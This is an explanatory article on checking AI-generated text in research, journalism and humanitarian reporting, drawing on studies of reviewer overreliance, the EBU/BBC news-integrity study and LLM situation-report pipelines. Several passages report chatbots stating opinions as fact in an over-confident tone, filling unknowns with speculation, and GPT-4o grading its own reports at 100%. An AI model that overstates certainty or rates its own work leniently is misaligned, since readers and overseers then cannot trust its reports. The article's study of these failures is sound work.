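A label on the whole answer has less effect. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Participants rated accuracy on a five-point scale, giving right answers an average of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. The wrong answers included a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. "High confidence" labels raised ratings by about 0.15 compared with "low confidence" labels, so wrong answers labeled "high confidence" seemed about as accurate as right answers labeled "low confidence".

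In interviews, some people took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought the chatbot had already verified the answer. A reviewer who believes the answer has been verified has little reason to check it.

The effect of confident wording also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges that models use in Japanese did less to prevent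 overreliance.

Rathi and colleagues multiplied these rates by the share of GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong in each language. They estimated that the chance of relying on a confidently worded wrong answer was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The calculation assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally, since participants never saw the answers themselves.

### Why reviewers miss errors

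In generated text, false sentences are usually as fluent as true ones, so the quality of the writing does little to help reviewers find errors. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in healthcare, reports that clinicians' corrections cut significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes another comparison, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the automated reviewer may have raised false alarms.

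A wrong suggestion can also mislead people who would have been right without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

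Rare errors are easier to miss. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes research on mammograms and airport baggage showing that people who seldom find a target often overlook it when it appears. Airports therefore insert fake threats into X-ray images. An editor could do the same by planting ten known errors in a copy of a report. A reviewer who finds eight of them has a recall of roughly 80%, at least for errors of that kind. The editor must then keep the planted errors out of the published version.

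Time pressure encourages shortcuts. A reviewer with two hours for 200 claims has 36 seconds for each, less than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent on a question when they didn't open a source. Cymek reports that health workers told interviewers they sometimes neglect double checks when short of time.

Reviewers may also pay less attention if they believe someone else has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of them received boards that a robot had already marked for defects. The robot marked every defect until the last quarter of the test, when it missed five. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so those working after the robot probably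 looked at some defects without noticing them.

In an earlier study of document checking, second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reviewer was highly reliable. A second check still helped in Cymek's later experiments, where pairs found more targets than people working alone, even when the second inspector saw the first one's marks and searched for less time. Hiding the marks kept second inspectors from cutting their effort. For the most important claims, an editor could likewise hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has made a judgment.

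### Four ways to divide the work

The report from the first section has 200 claims, 10 of them false, and the checker raises 28 flags, 9 of them correct. Suppose a person needs four minutes to check a claim, and 40 of the claims could do serious harm if wrong.

| What the person checks | Claims | Time | False claims among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 13 h 20 min | 10 |
| Only the flags | 28 | 1 h 52 min | 9 |
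| The 40 claims with the worst consequences | 40 | 2 h 40 min | about 2 |
| A random sample | 20 | 1 h 20 min | 1 on average |

The last column is the number of errors the reviewer looks at, and the reviewer will catch fewer. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of the correct flags, only about 7 of the 10 errors get corrected.

Checking only the flagged claims is the fastest way to find errors when the software is good. The reviewer also finds errors more often, because about a third of the flagged claims are false, compared with one in 20 in the whole report. But the reviewer never sees the errors the software missed. In *SpanUQ* (2026), people judged 2,000 short passages that a program had scored for uncertainty. Of the 291 high-uncertainty passages, 78% were wrong, as were 8.6% of the other 1,709. Someone who checked only the high-uncertainty passages would have missed about 39%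 of the errors.

Reviewers who check the claims that would do the most harm if wrong will find few errors, but those errors matter most. Such claims include drug doses, death counts, accusations against named people and, in the flood report, the number of people displaced. Checking both the flagged claims and the 40 high-stakes claims would take a little over four hours, since about six claims would be on both lists if the flags were spread evenly across the report.

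A random sample is a poor way to find individual errors. If a reviewer samples 20 of the 200 claims, each error has a 90% chance of being left out, and there is a 34% chance that all ten are. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, the sample needs 51 claims, which take almost three and a half hours to check. Even if all 20 sampled claims are true, the report could still contain 26 false ones.

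Sampling is more useful for deciding whether a whole report is fit to use. If 60 of the 200 claims were false, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. An editor can also sample claims that the software passed across many reports to estimate how many errors the software misses.

### When review costs more than it saves

Reviewing can use up most of the time a chatbot saves. Lijo (2026) recalls in *Counting the Bandages* that when OpenAI announced GDPval, its test on professional tasks, it said models could do the work roughly 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviewed GPT-5's output and redid whatever failed, the work was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Even with perfect drafts, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. If the flood report took 16 hours to write by hand, a full check of more than 13 hours would limit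 the speedup to 1.2 times.

Results from medicine are mixed too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real use, clinicians edited nearly all the drafts before sending them. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt that the drafts lightened their work.

These comparisons can be unfair to the chatbot, because human writing also contains errors and may need the same check. Lijo therefore compares the total time and the remaining errors with and without AI, and calculates how serious an error must be to outweigh the time saved. The same method shows when to stop checking the flood report. The 172 claims that passed the software contain one error, and checking them all takes about 11 and a half hours. That is worthwhile only if putting the error right after publication would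 take more work than that, as it could for a wrong drug dose but probably wouldn't for a misspelt village name.

More generally, let κ be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, *R* the time to fix it, and *c* the time it costs if it gets through. In Lijo's model, which assumes at most one important error per draft, checking pays if the chance of an error is above

κ / (*c* − *R*).

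If these times are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. A reviewer would need to see 352 error-free drafts in a row to be 95% confident that a chatbot's error rate was that low.

Faster checking makes more claims worth checking. A tool that shows the supporting passage beside each claim might cut the time per claim from four minutes to one, so a full check of the flood report would take 3 hours 20 minutes. Easier checking may also make people less likely to defer to the software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

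Knowledge also saves time. Someone who lives in the district capital knows which bank of the river it stands on and can approve sentence 4 of the sample paragraph in seconds. The same person may suspect that the figure of 48,000 displaced people is too high, but still has to open the bulletin to find the right number.

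## How newsrooms check generated text

Journalists had rules for deciding whether to print a statement long before chatbots existed. Most newsrooms want a named source, accurate quotations, a second source for disputed facts, a clear line between fact and opinion, and a public correction of mistakes. Each rule can also be used to check generated text. The failed answers in this table come from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of chatbot errors from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

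| What journalism asks for | Check on generated text | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A named source | Open the link and see whether it leads to the source the sentence names | Gemini credited CBC News with claims about the Los Angeles fires, but none of its five links led to CBC |
| A real quotation | Find the exact words, then check who said them | ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a quotation from his economy minister |
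| A second source for a disputed fact | Trace both sources back to see whether they share an origin | Perplexity presented news-agency reports as the work of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF |
| Fact kept apart from opinion | Find out who holds each opinion, and name that person | Copilot stated a politician's praise of NATO as fact |
| A public correction | Look for a newer version of the source, and correct every copy of the published text | Copilot described a bird-flu vaccine trial as under way, citing a BBC page from 2006 |

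The RTBF error could lead an editor to count one agency report as two sources if another newspaper also ran it. A chatbot can't be the second source either, because it may be repeating the first.

### The EBU and BBC study

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants 30 news questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, and each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists judged about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

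Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. The ratings were "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Each broadcaster's project team then reviewed the significant problems, which would remove false alarms but wouldn't find errors the journalists had missed.

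Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The 20% figure combines factual errors and misquotations, which the next table separates. The percentages in the table's last two columns are calculated from the study's counts.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual errors | Misquotations, among answers with quotations |
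|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini made no more factual errors than the others, even though its sourcing was far worse. It didn't link to any specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to Radio France" with no link to Radio France. The request to use a particular broadcaster may have prompted some of this, so the rate could be lower in ordinary use. Excluding Gemini's answers, about 34% had a significant problem.

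The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), continues with "45% of the time". This is an overstatement, because the 45% includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link or too little background. The study also found that 15% of answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content as a source misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies, which is closer to what the headline describes.

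The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring any of the four, but a general dislike of chatbots could still have affected their scores. The journalists didn't score human answers to the same questions, so the study doesn't show how much worse the assistants were than a reporter working quickly.

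### Missing context and an overconfident tone

The toolkit sorts the errors into 38 types, 14 of them about sourcing. Some of the others are easy to miss because the sentence itself is true. For example, ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the cited source, there was enough data to judge only 29 of the 219. The answer suggests that climate change intensified 11% of the events, but the share was 86% among those that researchers could assess. An editor can catch such errors by checking what the source's total includes.

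Generated text can also mislead by getting the order of events wrong. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared a man who had spent decades in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer called the answer unfair to the police and said it would have led to a complaint.

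The toolkit also lists "over-confident tone", a form of overstatement. For example, ChatGPT stated, without attributing the opinion to anyone, that Marine Le Pen's situation was a turning point in French politics. A reporter would have to name someone who holds that opinion or cut the sentence. A BBC reviewer complained that Gemini filled a gap in another answer with explanation when the accurate answer was "we don't know". The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. Because an assistant will probably give an answer even when none is known, an editor should consider whether anyone could know it yet.

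Checking matters most for news that changes quickly. 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Finnish reviewers noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates. In a report on a flood, an editor should check that all the casualty figures come from the same day, or put a date beside each.

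### What the results say about assistants now

The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well out of date, so its percentages don't describe the chatbots of late 2026. The BBC had run a similar test on its own about six months earlier, and the BBC's share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Part of the fall may be due to easier questions, because the second round was less likely to include developing stories. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would tend to make the improvement look smaller.

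When it published the results, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. It also reports that 10% of people in an international survey now use chatbots for news.

Newer tests by other organizations are more encouraging. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, wrote 30 questions based on foreign propaganda and put them to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly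 debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Widely shared falsehoods may be easier for chatbots to handle than ordinary news, though, because fact-checkers have often already written about them.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports accurate answers to many of the questions, but also several faults from the EBU's list. Chatbots presented old information as current, attributed claims inconsistently, and gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Some answers also changed from day to day, so a reporter who uses one should save a dated copy in case an editor repeats the question and gets a different answer.

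### Two Norwegian workflows

Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) reports that checking a generated summary may take a few seconds at Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, because the reporter who checks it also wrote the story. Trattner consulted three newspapers, and none had measured how long checking takes, so his figures are staff estimates. He directs a research centre that receives funding from Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, and he is preparing a grant application with another of the three newspapers.

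Schibsted also owns VG, Norway's largest newspaper, where a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use the system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. A journalist checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

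That rejection rate doesn't measure how good either model is. Suppose 10% of the suggestions are faulty, and the second model catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the good ones. It rejects 17% in total, and more than half of its rejections are false alarms. If 20% are faulty, and it still catches 80% of those but rejects only 1% of the good ones, it again rejects about 17%. Nearly all of its rejections are now right, but twice as many faulty suggestions get through. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check a sample of both the rejected and the accepted suggestions by hand. False alarms do little harm at this stage because they use computing time rather than a journalist's time.

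Reporters at Bergens Tidende publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't currently let AI write them, but a model writes a short version of each finished story. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the reporter spends up to a couple of minutes checking the short version and an editor spends another minute or two. Writing it by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. If the editor would spend the same time on a handwritten version, the system saves one to five minutes per story, or at most about an hour and 40 minutes a day across the newsroom.

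Vold guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses the main point. He told Trattner that the summaries "almost never" contain hallucinations, but Johanna Johansson of Schibsted called hallucinations "surprisingly common" in generated content overall. Trattner thinks both could be right, since summarizing one finished story is a narrow task and its writer may spot errors faster. Reporters may also miss some errors, which Bergens Tidende could test by planting some. It knows of no critical mistake that it has published in a summary.

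The arrangement may not work as well elsewhere. *The Daily Beast*, an American news site, tried AI-written summaries of about 150 words with safeguards in place, but an error still got through, as Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. Trattner also cites a survey of office workers who said each piece of poor AI-generated work took them nearly two hours to deal with. Those documents were longer than a news summary, and the person checking often hadn't done the original work.

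### Rules about using AI

Some newsrooms limit what staff may do with AI, which reduces the amount of generated text to check. Crikey, an Australian news site with a strict AI policy, took down a series of articles because a writer had used ChatGPT while editing them. The *Sydney Morning Herald* removed an article by an academic who admitted using AI to write it. Tobitt (2026) includes both cases in *AI in journalism*, a running list of mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette. These limits are hard to enforce because an editor often can't tell from a polished article whether the writer used a chatbot.

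European law also gives publishers a reason to keep human review. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires them to disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026). Article 50(4) doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a newsroom could qualify for the exemption and still publish errors.

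Existing press rules apply to generated text even when it is accurate. In the EBU study, ChatGPT named a young victim in a Norwegian court case. Norwegian news outlets had generally left the name out, and under the country's press code, reports on such cases should not normally identify children. Fact-checking alone would not have kept the name out, so an editor also has to ask whether the newsroom should publish it.

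### Three failures

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 of its quotations were faulty. Rosenbaum (2026) gives his account in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*. One quotation was attributed to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine language, and he says it also "fixed" some of the quotations.

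His editors challenged citations, and dead links and false identifiers were easy to spot. The false quotations went unnoticed because they read well, and nobody compared every quotation word for word with its source. If an AI tool can alter quotations during editing, that comparison has to come after the tool's last use, because a check on the first draft won't catch later changes. The problem came to light when a *New York Times* reporter asked for the source of one quotation, which any of the editors could have done.

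For his own account of the affair, Rosenbaum asked ChatGPT to explain OpenAI's position on truth and printed its reply as a quotation. The quotation may be accurate, but a chatbot doesn't speak for the company that made it. He needed a published policy or a statement from a spokesperson.

The *New York Times* made a similar mistake itself when it published an AI-generated summary of Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him, Tobitt reports. A verifier might have passed the sentence, because a summary can accurately describe someone's views without using their words. Quotations require a stricter test, which here would have meant finding the words in a recording or transcript of Poilievre speaking. Labelling each AI summary that a reporter keeps in the same notes as real quotations would also help prevent the mix-up.

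In the third case, checking the text wouldn't have been enough. The *Mississippi Free Press*, a non-profit news outlet, published an AI-generated column by an author who didn't exist. It suspected nothing until an invoice arrived under a different name. *Wired* had caught a fake freelance writer in the same way a year earlier. A byline is a claim that a particular person wrote the article, and neither outlet checked that claim in time. Editors could reasonably start by video calling the writer and messaging an editor who has worked with them before.

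Fake authors can also mislead reporters who use other sites as sources. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* describes a company that bought dozens of real news publications and ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. It later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". If two of its sites reported the same fact, they would look like two sources, even if no witness or document supported it.

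### Correcting the flood report

Suppose a newspaper prints sentence 1 of the sample paragraph, and a reader points out that the bulletin gives a different number of displaced people. If the editor quietly changed the figure online, anyone who had already read the article would still believe the wrong one. A public correction could read:

> An earlier version of this article said that floods had displaced 48,000 people in the northern district. The government bulletin of 3 May put the number displaced at 18,000 and the number affected at 48,000.

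The editor should also correct any headline or summary that a model wrote from the article, and notify other sites that republished the article. If a reporter used the same chatbot draft for other stories, the editor should search those for "48,000" too.

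## How humanitarian organizations check generated reports

The sample paragraph about the northern district could come from a situation report, a short update that aid agencies publish during an emergency. According to *Situation Report (Sitrep)*, guidance from the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA), such a report covers current needs, the response so far and the gaps, and new editions come out often early in an emergency. It goes to governments, donors, UN agencies and charities, which also supply much of its data. OCHA's *Situation Reports* explains that the report is meant to help these organizations coordinate, so that, for example, two agencies don't bring water to the same camp while a neighboring camp gets none.

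A needs assessment estimates how many people need help, how badly and where. Agencies use these estimates to plan their response for the coming year. The global standard is the *JIAF 2.0 Technical Manual* (2023) from the Inter-Agency Standing Committee (IASC), the forum in which the UN and other aid organizations coordinate their work. Under the manual, people are in need if a crisis has disrupted or threatens their safety, rights, living conditions or livelihood, and they can't get back to normal in time without extra help. They are a subset of the people affected. For example, a farmer who loses a crop but has savings and a dry house is affected but may not be in need.

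The manual combines statistics with four to six days of joint working sessions because no model in July 2023 could do the analysis reliably by itself. Models have improved enormously since then, but the sessions also get rival agencies to agree on one figure, which they would still need to do with better software.

### Why these reports are hard to check

The number of displaced people can change within a day as families reach the camps or go home, so two reports with different figures may both be correct for their dates.

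There may also be only one source, and it may have a reason to mislead. In a war, for example, the only count may come from one of the armies. ALNAP, a network that studies the quality of aid work, points out that people have an incentive to exaggerate their needs when aid is scarce, while a government may understate them to deny a crisis.

Local organizations now lead more of the humanitarian response, but their evidence is hard to find because they write in their own languages. ReliefWeb's *Piloting AI for Humanitarian Information* states that a large share of important reports in languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian is missing from international platforms. A search in English may find ten pages that repeat the government's figure and miss the one local report that disputes it.

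The best evidence for checking a report may be too sensitive to paste into a chatbot. A camp register would show the number of displaced people, but it also contains names and sometimes health records or refugee status. Humanitarian Advisory Group's *Using AI in humanitarian aid* mentions a cyberattack on the World Food Programme that exposed the details of about 600,000 households in Gaza. Many organizations therefore keep such data in closed systems or remove identifying details first. One international agency in Lebanon built an assistant from an open model that runs offline on the agency's own server. A checker without such a tool can still ask the camp manager for the total without the names.

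### The rules for evidence

ACAPS, a non-profit that analyses crises, considers a source's reputation and accuracy, whether independent sources agree with it, and whether the information is plausible in context. It also tells readers how confident it is and what it doesn't know. *How sure are you*, its guide to judging this information, teaches analysts to assess the source and the information separately, since a reliable ministry can publish a wrong count and a biased army spokesman can still report accurately. The guide also covers what to do when figures conflict.

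CARE's *Information sources* recommends comparing as many sources as possible, from health workers and teachers to suppliers. The comparison is useful only if the sources don't all repeat the same bulletin. A headteacher whose school has become a shelter can count the people in it, and a supplier knows how many water containers the camps ordered.

IOM, the UN's migration agency, asks its staff to check that the numbers in a report add up and to compare them with earlier reports. In the flood example, someone might add the 48,000 affected to the 18,000 displaced and report 66,000 victims. That would count the displaced people twice, because they are already among the affected. If yesterday's report had 17,000 displaced people and today's has 48,000, staff should find out why before publishing today's report.

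The Global Task Force on Cholera Control (GTFCC) defines categories specific to cholera. This table combines GTFCC's *Job aid for health authorities* (2025) with WHO's *Cholera Outbreak Toolbox*. A surveillance unit is the area for which health authorities collect case reports.

| Outbreak | What the surveillance unit must have |
|---|---|
| Suspected | At least two suspected cases within 7 days, or one with a positive rapid test |
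| Probable | Enough suspected cases with positive rapid tests within 14 days to reach a set threshold |
| Confirmed | At least one locally acquired case that a laboratory has confirmed |

A rapid test can help rule cholera out, but only a laboratory can confirm a case. A model that reads "tested positive" in a clinic's message could easily turn it into "confirmed". Counts are also easy to misread. Once health authorities know they have an outbreak, they test only some of the suspected cases, so "500 suspected, 12 confirmed" doesn't mean that 488 people tested negative.

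The share of suspected cases that turn out to be cholera varies widely. In *Estimating the proportion of clinically suspected cholera cases*, Wiens, Xu and colleagues (2023) combined results from many countries. The review *Navigating the cholera elimination roadmap in Zambia* gives their estimate as about 52%. *Clinical surveillance systems obscure the true cholera infection burden* reports a share of about one in ten in Sitakunda, a subdistrict in Bangladesh. At those rates, 500 suspected cases could mean 260 cases of cholera or 50. Neither rate can be applied to the northern district, so the report should give only the number of suspected cases, if anyone has it.

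Keeping the word "suspected" needn't delay help. GTFCC wants public health measures against diarrhoeal disease to start immediately, without waiting for the laboratory.

With these rules applied, the sample paragraph could read:

> As of 3 May, the government had counted 48,000 people affected by floods in the northern district and 18,000 displaced. We have no independent count and no estimate of how many people need aid. The government also suspects cholera in the district, but its bulletin gives no location or laboratory result. The district capital stands on the river's east bank (district map).

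The new version leaves out the sentence about Marten and Osei. It also leaves out the claim that floods double cholera risk, because nobody has found a source for it. This version has fewer findings than the original, but an agency can now see what to ask next. The location of the capital matters a lot to a truck driver if the bridge is down.

### A system that writes situation reports

In December 2025, researchers at the ISI Foundation in Turin published a system that produces a whole situation report without human help. Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri (2025), in *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting*, describe these steps:

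1. The program collects documents about one country from one week and cuts them into passages of four sentences.
2. It groups passages with similar meanings, so that those about clean water, for example, end up together.
3. GPT-4o writes questions about each group. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discards any that are vague, political, historical or about another place.
4. The program retrieves passages for each remaining question, and Gemini answers from them with citations.
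5. A correction step compares each claim with the retrieved passages and replaces citations that match badly.
6. GPT-4o combines the answers into summaries, and the program adds an executive summary based on the same passages.

A report costs less than two dollars to generate. Each citation shows the original passage with a link to the document, so a reader doesn't have to search a 40-page PDF for it.

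The correction step has a weakness that matters for figures. It scores each passage by

score = 0.8*J* + 0.2*C*,

where *J* is the number of words that the claim and the passage share, divided by the number of different words in the two together, and *C* is how close the passage is in meaning to the question. Suppose the claim is "Floods displaced 48,000 people in the northern district" and the passage is "Floods affected 48,000 people in the northern district". They share seven of nine different words, so *J* is 0.78. With "Floods displaced 18,000 people in the northern district", *J* is also 0.78. The false claim matches both passages well, although one contradicts it and the other doesn't support it.

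### What the missing quarter means for a user

Decostanzi and colleagues tested the system on six natural disasters and seven cases of conflict or violence, using 1,117 documents. Annotators checked 130 answers, which contained 983 claims and 1,146 citations. Citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support, was 76.4%. Citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim they follow, was 76.3%. About another 6% of claims were partially supported, and about another 6% of citations gave partial support.

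In a report of 200 claims, about 47 would therefore lack full support, with around 12 partially supported and 35 unsupported. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the unsupported share as 13.4%, which would be 27 claims instead of 35.) Some of these faults are mild, such as a claim that the model reasonably inferred from two passages. But Decostanzi and colleagues classed 3.0% of citations as hallucinations, or about seven in a report of this size, and the report does not mark them.

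A user who has time to check only part of the report should start with the numbers and place names that someone will act on. Answers that begin with a note that the sources are unclear also need checking, because the model sometimes went on to speculate when, under the sector's rules, it should have stopped there.

The report's summaries and figures need more care than the percentages suggest. The annotators checked citations in the answers, which GPT-4o then rewrote as the summaries that many readers will read first. The system ignores tables, where agencies often put their casualty and displacement figures, so it could miss a correct count in a table and cite an older one from the text.

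These scores measure how well the reports' claims are supported, not whether they are true. Five experts, four of them from UNICEF, compared the reports with those of two other systems. The experts liked the structure and depth, but did not rate any of the systems highly for reliability.

### When model graders agree with people

Decostanzi and colleagues also had a model judge whether answers were relevant and compared its verdicts with people's. They report an F1 of 81.0% and call the agreement high, although the model and the people gave the same verdict only 70.1% of the time.

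The published figures show why F1 looks better. The model approved 97.1% of the answers that people approved, but people agreed with only 69.5% of its approvals. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that it approved about 92% of all the answers, including roughly four in five of those that people had rejected. A grader that approved everything unread would have had an F1 of about 79%. (The same figures imply that people found about 66% of these answers relevant, while the paper reports 86.3% elsewhere, so the two results may come from different sets of labels.)

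Even perfect agreement on relevance would not show whether an answer is accurate. "Floods displaced 48,000 people" is a highly relevant answer to the question of how many people the floods displaced, even if the figure is wrong.

Model graders also gave higher scores than human graders in a test with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). For *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 write 60 reports on countries in or near conflict. Two senior UNDP employees answered a questionnaire about relevance, completeness and repetition, and gave the two models' reports 62% and 64% of the possible points. Three models given the same questionnaire produced average scores between 78% and 100%, including 100% from GPT-4o for its own reports.

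The test also checked where the claims came from. Scores for factual support ranged from 0.73 to 0.91 when the checker could search the web, but from 0.60 to 0.69 when it could use only the documents retrieved for the report. Some claims were therefore probably true but came from the model's memory, and a reader can't tell them from the rest by their style. All these models are now old, and newer ones may stay closer to their documents, but an agency would have to test that on its own reports.

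### Propaganda, translations and asylum cases

Data Friendly Space, a non-profit, runs GANNET SituationHub, a system that summarizes crises from sources its staff have selected. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the system took in government propaganda written in the style of an ordinary crisis update. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed the propaganda in the draft analysis, and Data Friendly Space staff removed it. Mahanta and Johnson describe the case from inside the organization in *Beyond the algorithm*.

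A verifier would have passed those sentences because they matched their source. It took someone who knew the publisher and could recognize the government's phrasing to catch them. A list of approved sources doesn't replace that person, since an approved news site can also reprint propaganda.

The same system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon, because of an error in how it labelled its sources. For the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it merged Gaza and the West Bank into one account. This made conditions in Gaza look less severe than they were and misdescribed the needs in the West Bank. Such an account would mislead an agency deciding where to send food, even if every number in it were correct. The team reconfigured the system to report on each governorate separately.

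Mahanta and Johnson recommend lighter review for background information and deeper review for anything that affects how agencies share out aid. This is sensible, but their account has no error rates, so it doesn't show how much the lighter review misses.

ReliefWeb, an OCHA service that publishes more than 50,000 reports a year, ran a pilot with the technology company Dataminr. It built prototypes to translate Arabic, Portuguese and Ukrainian documents into English and to extract figures such as the number of people affected. ReliefWeb never released the prototypes on its public site. Staff changes ended the pilot before testing was complete, and the extraction work had raised unresolved questions about consistency and validation.

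The caution about figures seems right. ReliefWeb's data service handles more than 400 million requests a year from other organizations' systems. If a model took the flood bulletin's figure of 48,000 people affected and stored it under "displaced", those systems could copy the number without anyone seeing that the bulletin said "affected". An extracted figure should at least be stored with its date, category and source sentence.

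ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross, researches conditions in the countries that asylum seekers come from. It uses a version of ChatGPT to draft short English and German summaries for its public database, ecoi.net, and staff check each one. They have found and corrected plausible but made-up details in the drafts. Such a detail in a summary could affect whether someone gets protection, even if the full document is accurate.

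*How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management* (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, 2026), a study by three London School of Economics master's students for ACCORD, describes this kind of checking. The students interviewed people at ACCORD and other organizations. Interviewees at ACCORD and the charity CARE International UK said that machine translations need human review, and professional translators still handle high-stakes documents. For sensitive material, the students recommend open models that ACCORD can run itself. The study describes how ACCORD checks its summaries, but the students interviewed few people and didn't count errors, so it doesn't show how well those checks work.

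### How many aid workers use these tools

Most generated text in the humanitarian sector probably comes from ordinary chatbots. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) reports a survey of 2,539 people from 144 countries and territories, conducted in May and June 2025. Of the respondents, 69% used commercial tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, and 22% said their organization had a formal AI policy. The main use was writing reports and proposals.

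Little had changed by January 2026, when 1,729 people answered a follow-up survey. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that 95.3% had used AI for work, but only 23.3% reported a formal policy. In local organizations, 13% of respondents reported a policy, compared with 39% in UN agencies. Without a policy, each worker has to decide which data may go into a chatbot and how much of the answer to check.

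Both surveys probably overstate how common AI use is among aid workers, because people chose whether to take part and the organizers recruited largely through their own online networks. Data Friendly Space, one of the organizers, also supplied the documents for the ISI test.

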